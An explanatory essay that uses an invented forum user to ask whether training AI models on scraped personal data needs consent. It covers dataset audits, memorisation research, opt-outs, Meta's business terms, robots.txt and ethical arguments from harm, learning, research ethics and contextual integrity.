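# Consent and AI models trained on scraped personal data: may you refuse your own data and still use the models?

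## What happens to personal data when a model is trained on the web?

Companies that build large language models and image generators train them on text and pictures copied in bulk from public web pages. Much of this material is personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, whoever wrote or posted it. The companies asked almost none of these people for permission. People disagree about whether they should have, and about how asking would work at that scale. Another question is how people who object should act now that the models exist.

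Mara, an invented example, has switched off the chatbot setting that lets the company train on her conversations. Some years ago she posted regularly on a public forum for relatives of people with dementia, mostly about her father, and she wants developers to leave those posts out of their datasets. She also uses the chatbot every day. It works as well as it does because its makers trained it on an enormous number of other people's posts, few of them with the writers' consent. May she withhold her own data and still use a model built from everyone else's? A critic might call her a free rider, an accomplice or a hypocrite. Whether any of those charges is fair depends partly on what developers do with a forum post and on what her two refusals can achieve.

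### From a web page to a dataset

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that fetches a page, saves it, and adds the links it finds there to a list of pages to fetch next. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, distinguishes targeted from untargeted scraping in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft. In targeted scraping the operator limits the crawler to certain pages, such as those in one language or on one topic, while in untargeted scraping the crawler follows whatever links it finds. A short starting list can then grow to cover a large part of the internet, and the operator may have little idea whose data it holds.

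Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages, instead of collecting pages themselves. *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) lists several well-known training datasets that are filtered versions of Common Crawl, including Google's C4. The filters remove duplicates, error messages and abusive language.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reports that dataset builders have largely ignored personal data, and that those who do filter it rely on matching patterns of characters because more sophisticated detectors are too slow for this much text. It estimates that the Pile, a public dataset of 383 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), contains 12.6 million email addresses and 4.4 million IP addresses. Pattern matching also makes mistakes, such as flagging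 2147483647, a maximum integer familiar to programmers, as a Dallas phone number. It can't detect personal information that has no fixed format, such as Mara's account of her father getting lost on the way home.

Few developers of commercial models disclose their training data, so outsiders mostly study public datasets. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited one of the largest, DataComp CommonPool, which pairs 12.8 billion images with captions from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They took a random 0.1% of the entries, about 12.8 million, and tried to download them in April 2025, but a fifth of the links no longer worked. Software read any text in the images and flagged details such as names and card numbers. It wrongly flagged many items, so the researchers checked flagged items by eye.

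The team found credit cards with their security codes, driver's licences, US social security numbers, birth certificates and passports from various countries, including a child's. The paper shows examples of these documents but gives no total. For CVs, a keyword search produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of those, the team found a LinkedIn profile, news item or similar page that matched on at least three details. Scaled up to the whole dataset, that comes to between 136,000 and 200,000 CVs of real people whom a stranger could find online, and the method misses anyone without a public profile. Some CVs gave a home address, a religion, a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

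The figure for faces is much larger. CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, but an estimated 100 to 119 million images in the full dataset still have unblurred faces. Most of these faces are tiny, and many would be hard to recognise. To make the estimate, the team ran a different face detector over 100,000 random images and checked by hand the 1,445 where it found a face and the original tool had found none. Of these, 854 did show a human face.

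CommonPool's makers meant it for research, and it is unclear which companies have trained on it. But it overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, an older collection that the developers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney used, so the audit is decent evidence of what goes into commercial image models, though not of what they can output.

### From a dataset to a model

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. The language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. The procedure treats sentences about people like any others, so Mara's post about her father adds a few hundred more tokens to predict. Later rounds, known as fine-tuning, use smaller and more selective material, such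 as questions paired with good answers, to turn the text predictor into a model that can hold a conversation.

Users' own chats are another source of training data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's written policies do not mention the practice, so they relied on a notice inside its chatbot. Business customers' chats are typically excluded by default. The policies date from May 2025, apart from one later change by Anthropic. The company had trained on chats only with a user's explicit permission, but in August 2025 it announced that it would do so unless the user objected. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to choose.

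People often confuse these two sources of data. Chats come from account holders, who have accepted terms of use and can often switch off training on their chats. Scraped pages concern people who may have no dealings with the developer and may not know the page exists. Mara's switch applies to her chats but not to her forum posts.

Some cases fall in between. Meta owns social networks as well as a chatbot, and its policy allows training on posts, photos and captions, but not on private messages. Reddit has sold Google access to its users' posts. If Mara's forum did the same, her writing could reach a developer without scraping.

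Even for chats, users can opt out only of future training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* explains that turning training off keeps both new and stored chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in Anthropic's existing models and in any training that has already begun. Anthropic may still use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers to improve its safety models.

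### What stays in the model

A trained model mostly holds patterns that thousands of texts share, rather than copies of the texts themselves. These include how English sentences are structured, what the early signs of dementia are, and how worried relatives tend to write. It also holds some particular passages well enough to reproduce them, which is called memorisation. The two are hard to tell apart, because a good predictor will sometimes correctly complete a sentence that was never in its training data.

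In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared passages a model was trained on with newer ones to distinguish memorisation from ordinary predictability. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in that data and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. It did so for 0.74% of them. For similar passages from entries dated after the training data ended, they put the rate at 0.04%, based on a single passage that turned out not to be new. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the rates were 7.54% and 1.84%, so about a quarter of what looks like memorisation at that length could be ordinary predictability.

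How much a model memorises varies enormously between texts. Cooper and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on whole books, using newer books by the same authors as the comparison. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and practically nothing of *Killer Instinct*. "Memorised" here means only that a passage is far more probable than comparable unseen text. If a passage appears with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. Their test can detect memorisation at around $p = 10^{-21}$, where a 95% chance of seeing the passage takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts, more than anyone will ever make. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long, near-verbatim stretches of books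 from commercial models too.

Evidence conflicts on whether models memorize personal details. Subramani and colleagues took 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a dataset used to train Pythia-6.9b, and gave the model the text that came just before each one. It completed 13.6% of them exactly. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, object that the prompts in such tests often reveal the answer. If a prompt contains someone's name and employer, the model can guess much of the email address. Many of the phone numbers their own models completed came after a fax number or extension that differed by a digit or two. When they kept only prompts that had little overlap with the answer, recovery fell to near zero across 32 languages.

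They worked with different models, so this does not by itself cancel the earlier result, but some of the 13.6% is presumably guesswork. However, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes 5,000 prompts to GPT-J-6B that contained only an empty email header, with no name to guess from. The replies contained 374 distinct addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. All of these models are small and old by 2026 standards.

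A model is less likely to memorise Mara's posts than a bestseller, because repetition in the training data makes memorisation likelier and hardly anyone has copied her posts elsewhere. Most likely, her posts changed the model's parameters only very slightly and no prompt will reproduce them verbatim, but she has no practical way to check this.

### Why deletion is hard

Suppose Mara asks the developer to remove her posts from the model. Each adjustment in training starts from parameters that all the earlier text has already shaped, so no particular group of parameters comes from her posts alone. The sure way to remove them is to retrain the model from scratch without them, and no developer will readily do that for one person. The US Federal Trade Commission has forced three companies to delete algorithms along with the personal data used to build them, as King and colleagues note, but as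 of 2025 it had not acted against a large developer of language models.

Machine unlearning methods alter a finished model so that it stops producing the targeted information, and they take less computation than retraining. The information often remains in the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) shows that a simple linear decoder could still recover it from the model's internal states. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports that apparent forgetting varied greatly across equivalent questions in different languages and scripts. The EDPB accepts that present techniques cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, and it treats reliable unlearning as something that may come later. In the meantime, developers can filter the output, which stops a chatbot from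 displaying a fact but does not change the model.

Datasets are easier to edit than models, but edits don't reach copies people already have. People have downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, and removing an entry from the public list does not delete images already saved on other servers. Someone also has to agree to remove the data. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's authors replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since LAION distributes only links.

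### "This is about me" and "I made this"

AI developers face more than fifty lawsuits over training data, and much of the public debate is about copyright. People can object on copyright grounds that their work was copied without permission, or on privacy grounds that the data is about them. With a photograph, these are usually different people, because the photographer tends to own the copyright and the face is someone else's.

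One of Mara's posts raises both copyright and data protection issues. Say she wrote four paragraphs about the night her father left the house in his slippers and a neighbour brought him back. She owns the copyright, though she has probably licensed the text to the forum under its terms, as social media users generally do. The post is also personal data about her, her father and perhaps the neighbour. Her father has no copyright claim because he wrote none of it, even though the most sensitive facts in it are about him.

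Resolving one complaint may not resolve the other. If a developer paid Mara for a licence, that would settle the copyright but do nothing for her father. If a chatbot retold the story in new words, he would be just as exposed, but copyright law would be of little use because it does not protect facts. Removing every name might help him, but it would not satisfy an author who objects to the copying. EU law treats the two complaints differently. Copyright lasts for seventy years after the author's death, while data protection law, as Constantin and colleagues explain, lets people keep rights over information about themselves even after they have made it public.

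Hong and colleagues count eleven roles between a web page and a finished model, from the person who uploads a photo to the platform that distributes the dataset. Three parties matter most for consent: the people in the data, the developers (with whoever collects data for them) and the users. Solove and Hartzog observe in *The Great Scrape* (2025) that the people in the data have mostly been absent from lawsuits over scraping, which tend to be between companies and about property and contracts. The three parties overlap: Mara is both in the data and a user, while her father, who has never opened a chatbot, is only in the data.

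## Does posting online, accepting terms or not opting out count as consent?

Developers asked almost nobody before training on web pages, but their defenders can argue that people agreed indirectly. Mara posted on a forum that anyone could read, and she accepted its terms when she joined. She may have left the chatbot's training setting on for a while before she found it. The forum's owner may never have told crawlers to stay away. Whether any of this amounts to consent depends on what consent is for.

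### What consent does

A surgeon who operates on a patient without permission wrongs her, even if the operation goes well, because she has a claim that others leave her body alone. Consent waives such a claim. If she agrees to an operation, the surgeon may make a cut that would otherwise be an assault, but only as part of that operation. Where a person has no such claim, others don't need her consent, which is why anyone may look at a house from the street without asking the owner.

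Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or something a person has to communicate. The disagreement matters little here, because a developer can only know that someone consents through some outward sign.

Saying "yes" waives a claim only under certain conditions. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, trace the modern conditions to medical ethics after the Second World War, which required patients to be competent to decide, have adequate information and choose voluntarily. For personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires consent to be specific, with separate agreement for each purpose, and given through a "clear affirmative act". People can withdraw it at any time. Mara could meet all of these conditions if a developer approached her properly. Her father might not, because his dementia may have left him unable to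 weigh the decision, however well someone explains it.

### Is training too open-ended to agree to?

Pistilli and Trevelin think generative AI causes problems for even carefully obtained consent, partly because people can't foresee everything a model might produce from their data. They imagine a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings for audiobook narration. The model could later produce her voice endorsing a politician or delivering hate speech. Companies can also infer sensitive facts from data that looks harmless. In a much-repeated case, the US retailer Target predicted which customers were pregnant from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products, and a father learned about his daughter's pregnancy after she received adverts for baby goods.

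Timing is the other difficulty. An operation ends, but a trained model stays in use, its developers keep adjusting it, and its output may end up in the training data of later models. Someone who agreed once may never have a natural occasion to reconsider. If she does withdraw, the developer can't easily remove her data from the model. France's data protection authority recommends that developers who still hold their training data retrain periodically to honour withdrawal requests, unless the burden would be disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people who agree to share their data help build systems that later narrow their choices. For example, a lending model might class them as a bad risk.

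These are good reasons to distrust vague permissions, but they don't show that valid consent to training is impossible. People often consent to things whose consequences they can't list or can't undo. An author doesn't know what readers will do with her book, and a kidney donor can't have the kidney back. They need to understand the kind of act they are permitting and its serious risks, including that they can't undo it. A developer could tell Mara that it wants her posts to train a general-purpose model, that the model might occasionally reproduce a passage, and that she could withdraw the posts from future training but not from the finished model. If she then said yes, her consent would seem morally sound, although the GDPR's rule on withdrawal might still cause the developer legal trouble. The voice actor's case is different because a fake political endorsement is a further act that her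 permission for audiobooks never covered.

So a person can consent to training if someone explains it to her and asks. With public posts, nobody did.

### Posting in public

The argument that posting implies consent goes roughly like this:

1. People who post on an open web page know, or should know, that anyone can read and copy what they post.
2. Someone who knowingly makes material available for a kind of use, when she could have kept it private, permits that use.
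3. Training is a use of that kind.
4. So people who post publicly permit training.

Something like the second premise has a long history in American law. In the 1890 article that launched the right to privacy in the United States, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis also wrote that the right ends when a person publishes the facts herself.

The argument doesn't fit Mara's posts well because they are old. When she wrote them, she expected other relatives and perhaps a curious neighbour to read them, but hardly anyone outside the field had heard of language models. Someone who posts in 2026 has probably heard that companies scrape the web.

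Even for her, though, the second premise looks false, because expecting something is different from permitting it. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked knows that a thief may take it, but she hasn't given anyone permission to take it. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other sites for a facial recognition tool that police forces use. Many of the people pictured had posted the photographs publicly, but it would be strange to conclude that they had agreed to be included in police searches indefinitely. If foreseeing a use counted as consenting to it, a company could get permission for anything by announcing its plans and waiting for people to carry on as before.

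A defender can reply that people who publish, unlike people who leave a bicycle outside, are addressing strangers and accept that strangers will use what they read in unforeseen ways. A nurse might learn from Mara's post how families experience a diagnosis, a novelist might borrow the detail of the slippers, and a sociologist might count how often relatives mention guilt. None of them has to ask her first, and public discussion would hardly be possible if they did.

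That seems right about the nurse, but the nurse's reading would be permissible without Mara's consent. Suppose Mara had added a line forbidding nurses to learn anything from her post. They could have ignored it, because she never had a claim against their learning from it and so had nothing to waive. If training resembles what the nurse does, developers don't need Mara's consent either. If it differs in some way that matters, perhaps because a company copies the whole post, keeps it and may reproduce it, then her willingness to have strangers read the post doesn't cover training. Either way, implied consent adds nothing to the developer's case. The underlying disagreement is about whether people have a claim against training at all.

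Posting could amount to consent on a site where everyone understood it that way. Wikipedia comes fairly close, because its editors agree, each time they save a change, to release their text under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. But that licence covers the editors' copyright, and editors can't consent on behalf of the people they write about.

### Accepting terms: the Meta case

A contract, unlike a forum post, records agreement to something. In October 2026 Meta announced new terms for business accounts, which organisations use to run pages and advertise on its platforms. Under the terms, due to take effect on October 30, account holders would have let Meta crawl any website associated with the account and use the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products (quoted in Cole, 2026, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*).

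Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based publication about journalism, reported the clause on October 15. The next day, according to the timeline in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026), Meta deleted the word "train" and limited the uses to "advertising and business products". On October 23 it postponed the terms to November 20. Publishers and politicians in several countries kept objecting, and courts in Norway and Brazil issued preliminary injunctions. By November 5 Meta had paused the change indefinitely and taken the draft offline, leaving its existing terms in force.

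If the terms had taken effect and a shop owner had kept using her account, it would be hard to say what she had agreed to. *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Ortutay and Ciobanu, 2026) quotes Meta's spokesman, who said the company wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites, for use in adverts and recommendations, and was not trying to scrape news sites. The wording allowed far more than that. Two weeks after Meta deleted "train", the UK's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), still thought the terms could let Meta use business websites to develop its own products, including AI features, though a reader who noticed the deletion might reasonably have assumed that training was now ruled out. A company that describes one use but drafts its terms to cover many does not get specific consent to the others.

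In *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, Heer (2026) reports lawyers' opinions that the revised terms might also have overridden the instructions site owners leave for crawlers. If so, the same owner could have refused Meta's crawler on her website but admitted it through her advertising account, perhaps without knowing she had let it in.

She may not have been able to say no. In an earlier post, *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, Heer (2026) found no apparent way to refuse short of deleting the account. The CMA opened an investigation on October 30 into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position by giving businesses no choice over how it used their content; it has not decided whether Meta broke the law. David Hume made a similar complaint in 1748 about the theory that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He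 compared such people to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who supposedly accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Leaving Instagram is much less serious than drowning, and acceptance might be free enough for a business that barely uses it, but a shop that finds most of its customers there is closer to Hume's passenger.

The head of the Association of American Publishers also concluded that Meta had implicitly admitted it needs permission by asking for it. This doesn't follow, because a company that expects to win a lawsuit may still ask for permission so that it can avoid a trial.

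The dispute was mainly about publishers' websites, but Meta would also have gotten the personal data on them. If Mara's forum had a business account to advertise its support meetings, the forum's owner could have given Meta access to her posts without her ever seeing the terms. Ordinary Facebook and Instagram users had less to lose from the change because Meta can already train on their public posts, as Ortutay and Ciobanu note.

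### Not opting out

Silence can be consent. Suppose the chair of a committee says, "We'll meet on Tuesday at three unless anyone objects," and waits. If nobody speaks, a member who complains on Wednesday that she never agreed has a weak case. The philosopher A. John Simmons used an example of this sort in the 1970s to work out when silence counts as consent. The members must know that the chair is inviting objections, and they need a definite and reasonable time in which to object. Objecting must also be easy and must not do them too much harm. Without these conditions, silence could have many other explanations, such as a member being out of the room.

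Chatbot settings can come fairly close to this. When Anthropic began training on consumers' chats in 2025, it gave existing users a deadline for choosing, and a user who refuses can keep using the chatbot, as Mara does. Someone who read the notice, understood it and left training on has arguably consented, but the company can't distinguish her from someone who closed the notice to get on with her work. At other companies, a user might learn of the default only from the privacy policy. King and colleagues had to read 28 documents to find out what six developers do, which is more than anyone will read before using a chatbot.

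Meta's procedure is harder to use. According to Cole, people in the UK and the EU who object to the use of their information for Meta's AI have to go through several menus in the privacy centre to reach a form that asks for their reasons. Two users who posted instructions said that Meta had approved their objections. Some people would stay silent to avoid giving written reasons, so silence is weaker evidence of consent when reasons are required. Users in the United States don't see the option. Cole, whose accounts are American, could see it when she made her connection look as if it came from London, but clicking it produced an error page. Since Meta doesn't offer American users the form, their silence isn't consent.

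Scraping doesn't meet the first condition. The people in Common Crawl's archive got no message inviting them to object, and most of them don't know they are in it. Even if a developer published a removal form that took ten seconds to fill in, the silence of Mara's father wouldn't count as consent. European law doesn't treat silence as consent in any case, because it requires an affirmative act. A company that trains on Europeans' data unless they object has to rely on some other legal ground.

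An opt-in rule avoids the problem by treating silence as a refusal. It would not fix the defects of the Meta terms, though, since people can tick a box without reading the text, or only because the service won't work until they do. An opt-in rule would also leave developers with much less data, because most people ignore most requests. That loss is relevant to whether consent should be required, but it doesn't mean that people who failed to reply have consented.

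### Signals that machines can read

Website administrators can use a text file called robots.txt to list which crawlers should stay out and which parts of the site crawlers should avoid. Crawlers can ignore the file, and in most places the law doesn't require them to obey it. Germany does require it, except when the crawling is for scientific research. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a missing robots.txt file is not consent.

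Site owners also refuse in other ways. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for copyright notices, watermarks, terms of service and robots.txt files in English-language samples of CommonPool, the collection of 12.8 billion captioned images in which Hong's earlier audit found passports and CVs.

About 2.6% of the images they could still download had a copyright notice in the caption, in the picture itself or in the metadata, the technical details stored in the image file. That rate would mean roughly 122 million images in the English part of the full dataset. Few images had a notice in more than one of these places, so a developer who searched only the captions would miss most of the notices. Watermarks were more common. The team checked 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106, which suggests a rate of between 9% and 13%. The best of the four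 software detectors they tried missed about four in ten watermarked images, and roughly half of the images it flagged had no watermark.

The team read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, which together account for a little under half of the sample. About 60% of these images came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping, but only 3.2% came from domains whose terms also explicitly prohibit AI use. These figures are rough because nearly half of the images were on servers run by hosting and delivery companies, whose terms may differ from those of the website that displayed the picture. CommonPool lists the address of each image but not of the page it appeared on, so users of the dataset cannot look up the right terms.

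The robots.txt files for the same domains show whom administrators want to keep out:

| Bot named in the file | Images on sites that name it | Share on sites that block it entirely |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 578,498 | 93.1% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 353,324 | 88.8% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 301,344 | 87.0% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 224,200 | 100.0% |
| Googlebot-Image (Google's image search) | 224,268 | 0.0% |
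| Any bot the file doesn't name | 475,139 | 3.9% |

The percentages cover only sites that mention the bot, and administrators who name GPTBot usually do so to block it. The counts are of images rather than sites, so a few large platforms may account for much of the pattern. Still, the contrast with Google's image search shows that these administrators want people to find their pictures but don't want AI companies to collect them.

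The blocks do little to keep the images out of training. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so the administrators who now block its bot probably did so after it had archived their pages. CommonPool still links to those images. Anyone training on the dataset has to download them again, and by default the download software doesn't identify itself as GPTBot or the other named crawlers, so rules against those crawlers don't affect it. Only a rule against all bots would apply, and few sites have one because it would also remove them from search engines.

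Better compliance would help site owners more than it would help Mara, who can't edit the robots.txt file that the forum's administrator writes. The administrator might block crawlers to save money on servers or to sell the posts to a developer. Neither blocking crawlers nor allowing them reliably shows what the members want. Lee and colleagues had to define the "owner" of an image as whoever put it on a web page, because tracing the real owner was too difficult, and the person pictured is often neither of them. They call for a single recognised way to give or refuse permission, and they favour opt-in because many people don't know that scraping happens. In the meantime, a developer who gets past a block can hardly claim that anybody agreed.

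### What people say they want

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Among practitioners, 64% were against and 31% in favour. The paper discusses the answers as views about copyright, but the question didn't mention copyright, and respondents may have been thinking of privacy or pay.

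The exact figures deserve little weight. Loakman and Lin recruited people in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents were European, and more than half were born between 1981 and 1996. Only 10% of the public respondents expected AI to be good for society in the long run, compared with 17% of Americans in a Pew survey.

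Survey answers don't give or withhold anyone's consent, however representative the sample. The 4% can't waive Mara's claims, and a respondent who thinks companies should ask first hasn't told any particular company to leave her posts alone. A majority can't settle whether people have a claim against training either, since most people could be mistaken about that. But opinions do matter to the argument from public posting, because posting can signal permission only where people generally understand it that way. A result this lopsided is some evidence that they don't, even from a skewed sample.

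More than half of the public respondents used general-purpose chatbots in their free time. Since 90% opposed training without consent, at least four in ten must have used chatbots while opposing such training, a position close to Mara's.

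## Can training without consent be justified?

No company could find and ask everyone whose data appears in billions of web pages. If training on people's data without their consent always wrongs them, nobody may train a model on the open web. Anyone who thinks developers may do so has to justify it on grounds other than consent.

The difficulty of asking everyone doesn't justify training without consent. Someone who takes a penny from each of a million bank accounts isn't excused because writing to all the owners would take too long. Developers also create some of the difficulty when they scrape indiscriminately. The European Data Protection Board gives two examples of how developers should tell people about scraping. In the first, a developer collects a huge volume of posts going back twenty years, with no names attached, and a public notice plus some safeguards is enough. In the second,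 a developer wants to fine-tune a model on two years of discussion among a closed group of 5,000 people. It has their names and email addresses, so it should inform each of them. A developer that can write to 5,000 people can also ask for their consent. Asking is hardest for pretraining, which uses text from far more people than any other stage.

### "Nobody is harmed"

A defender of training could say that Mara is no worse off than if the developer had skipped her posts, and that an act wrongs nobody if it leaves nobody worse off.

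The claim about harm is plausible for Mara, but it isn't true of everyone. Hong and colleagues found passports and CVs with home addresses in a public image dataset. A thief could use these without using a model. The EDPB adds that a model connected to web search might identify people who meant to post anonymously. It also says that people who feel watched may censor themselves, though it doesn't estimate how often this happens. If relatives of people with dementia write less frankly because they expect companies to collect their posts, the forum also becomes less useful to later readers.

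Since developers can't tell in advance whom they will harm, a defender of training without consent has to claim that the risk to each person is tiny. But tiny risks add up across a large dataset. If, hypothetically, training seriously harmed one person in ten million, a dataset covering two billion people would harm about two hundred. The benefits of training might still justify that harm, but a defender who argues this can no longer say that nobody is harmed.

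The other assumption, that a harmless act can't wrong anyone, looks false. In 2006, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagined a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out and naps in your bed. He brings his own sheets and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, but he has wronged you, because you get to decide who sleeps in your bed. Similarly, a receptionist who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity, and never tells anyone, has wronged the neighbour by invading their privacy.

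The EDPB treats loss of control over personal data as a harm in itself. It says people have an interest in deciding what happens to their data, and that scraping can defeat that interest when, without their knowledge, a company trains a model on something they published for another purpose.

But a bedroom and a medical file are closed to strangers, whereas Mara invited strangers to read her posts. She gave up control over who reads them, so training wrongs her as the nap wrongs the homeowner only if she kept control over something else, such as bulk copying or use in a commercial product. Ripstein's example shows that a developer can't defend itself just by saying it caused no harm, but not that Mara has a claim against training. That depends on how training compares with what her readers may do without asking.

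### "A model learns as a reader does"

A nurse may read Mara's post and learn from it without asking her. Many defenders of training think a model does much the same when it picks up patterns from a great deal of text and then produces something new. They argue that if people don't need permission to learn from public pages, developers don't need permission to train on them.

The comparison fits part of what happens in training. Most of what a model learns is general patterns, and no single poster has a claim over those. A sociologist could run software over ten thousand posts to find such patterns without obviously wronging anybody.

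The comparison between training and reading starts to fail with copying. Before training a model, the developer downloads and stores the posts, and it may pass the dataset on. The nurse's browser also makes a copy, but a temporary one. If she instead saved every post on the forum, including ones that their authors later deleted, and put the folder online for her colleagues, "I was only learning" would be a poor excuse. A developer can correctly reply that it has no other way to train a model, but it is then defending the copying by its results and no longer claiming to do what any reader does.

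Memorisation raises a different problem, because people memorise things too. The nurse might remember the father's slippers and name for years, but she knows not to mention the name at dinner. A model lacks that discretion unless its developers build it in, and their filters are imperfect. A careless nurse might reveal the name to a few people, but if a popular model has memorised a phone number, anyone who finds the right prompt can get it.

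Solove and Hartzog's argument in *The Great Scrape* relies heavily on scale. They argue that scraping makes information so easy to obtain and keep that it differs in kind from a person looking at pages one by one. They cite US Supreme Court decisions that recognise a privacy interest in some public records that are hard to gather, and in the movements of a car that anyone on the street could have watched. But those cases concerned a lot of information about one person, while pretraining data usually contains a little about each of many people. The precedents would apply better to a chatbot with web search that combined Mara's posts, job and address to answer a single question.

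The commercial purpose of training seems to matter less than critics often suppose. Novelists sell their books, and a private hospital may employ the nurse. Profit doesn't make permissible learning wrong, although it makes it harder for a company to claim that it couldn't afford to ask for consent.

People may learn without asking because a rule against it would have to govern what goes on in their heads, which a rule against training would not. AI companies also don't treat scraping as mere reading when others do it to them. *The Great Scrape* recounts that Microsoft changed its terms to forbid scraping of its own sites although its affiliate OpenAI had scraped much of the web, and that Meta sued a company it had once hired to do scraping after that company began to scrape Meta. This inconsistency doesn't make the companies wrong about training, but it suggests that they see a difference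 between a person reading a site and a bot scraping it.

### Public benefit and the ethics board

Medical researchers sometimes use people's data without consent, and with good reason. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a sedative makes dementia patients fall more often, and needs 40,000 old records to find out. Many of the patients have died or moved. Those who answered a letter asking for consent might differ from those who didn't, which would distort the result. An ethics board may well waive consent for a study like this. A developer could argue that training is similar, since it intrudes very little on each person and benefits many people.

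US federal research rules, known as the Common Rule, allow such a waiver only if the study carries no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk people meet in daily life. The hospital can meet this condition by keeping the records secure. Training probably meets it for Mara, but not for someone whose passport is in the dataset. A board also judges one study with a stated question, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model can't list what people will do with it.

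Next, the researchers must show that they couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver. Developers couldn't get consent from everyone whose data is on the web, but a board would also ask whether they need all of that data. They might not, since some developers have trained models only on public-domain and openly licensed text.

The researchers must also need the data in identifiable form. Developers do badly on this condition because most dataset builders leave names in, whereas hospitals commonly replace patients' names with codes before researchers see the records. The EDPB suggests replacing names with placeholders during training, or using synthetic data where feasible. Developers can't remove every name, since a model has to be able to identify the president of France, but it can learn that people with dementia wander at night without Mara's father's name.

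The waiver must also not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. This condition can't settle much, because the dispute is about whether Mara has a right to refuse training.

Finally, researchers should give people relevant information afterwards when appropriate. Developers could do something similar by publishing a searchable list of the page addresses they scraped and the dates, which the EDPB calls good practice. Without such a list, Mara can't find out who has her posts.

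Under international guidelines for health research, a study should also have important social value. Training a model could meet this condition, since a chatbot that explains a diagnosis to a patient's frightened daughter at night is worth a lot to her. But a company sells access to its model, while a hospital publishes its findings for everyone, which is one reason some ethicists think patients have a duty to share their records.

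The largest difference is that the hospital's researchers have to persuade a board that can turn them down, while a developer decides for itself whether the benefits of its product justify the risks to strangers. The comparison does support training without consent if most names are removed, the sources are public and someone independent checks the plan, but commercial pretraining today falls far short of those conditions.

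### The norms of the setting

The arguments so far have treated all web pages alike. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who set out her theory of contextual integrity in 2004, thinks people's privacy is intact when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. She describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. A doctor who tells a specialist about a patient's drinking follows the norms of medicine, but a doctor who tells the patient's employer the same thing breaks them.

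On Mara's forum, relatives give and get support by telling each other about symptoms, quarrels and guilt. Anyone can read the posts, but members expect readers to be sympathetic or at least discreet. When a developer trains on the posts, the recipient is a company, and perhaps eventually any user who prompts the model in the right way. The terms change too, since the company offers the members no support and owes them no discretion. This looks like a breach of the forum's existing norms.

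Suppose Mara's employer has posted a short biography of her on its website, with her job title, degrees and photograph. The employer wants customers, journalists and recruiters to read it and pass it on. If a model learns from the page that Mara runs the Lisbon office and repeats this to a user who asks, the information spreads much as the employer intended. A company that used the photograph for facial recognition would break the norms that govern the use of the page.

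Nissenbaum doesn't think every departure from existing norms is wrong, since that would rule out most new technology. A new flow of information can be legitimate if it serves the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old one did. A developer could argue that its chatbot serves the purpose of Mara's forum, helping families cope, and reaches many more of them. This is a serious argument, but the forum depends on frank posts, so training could damage it if members began to hold back. Knowing whether they would requires evidence.

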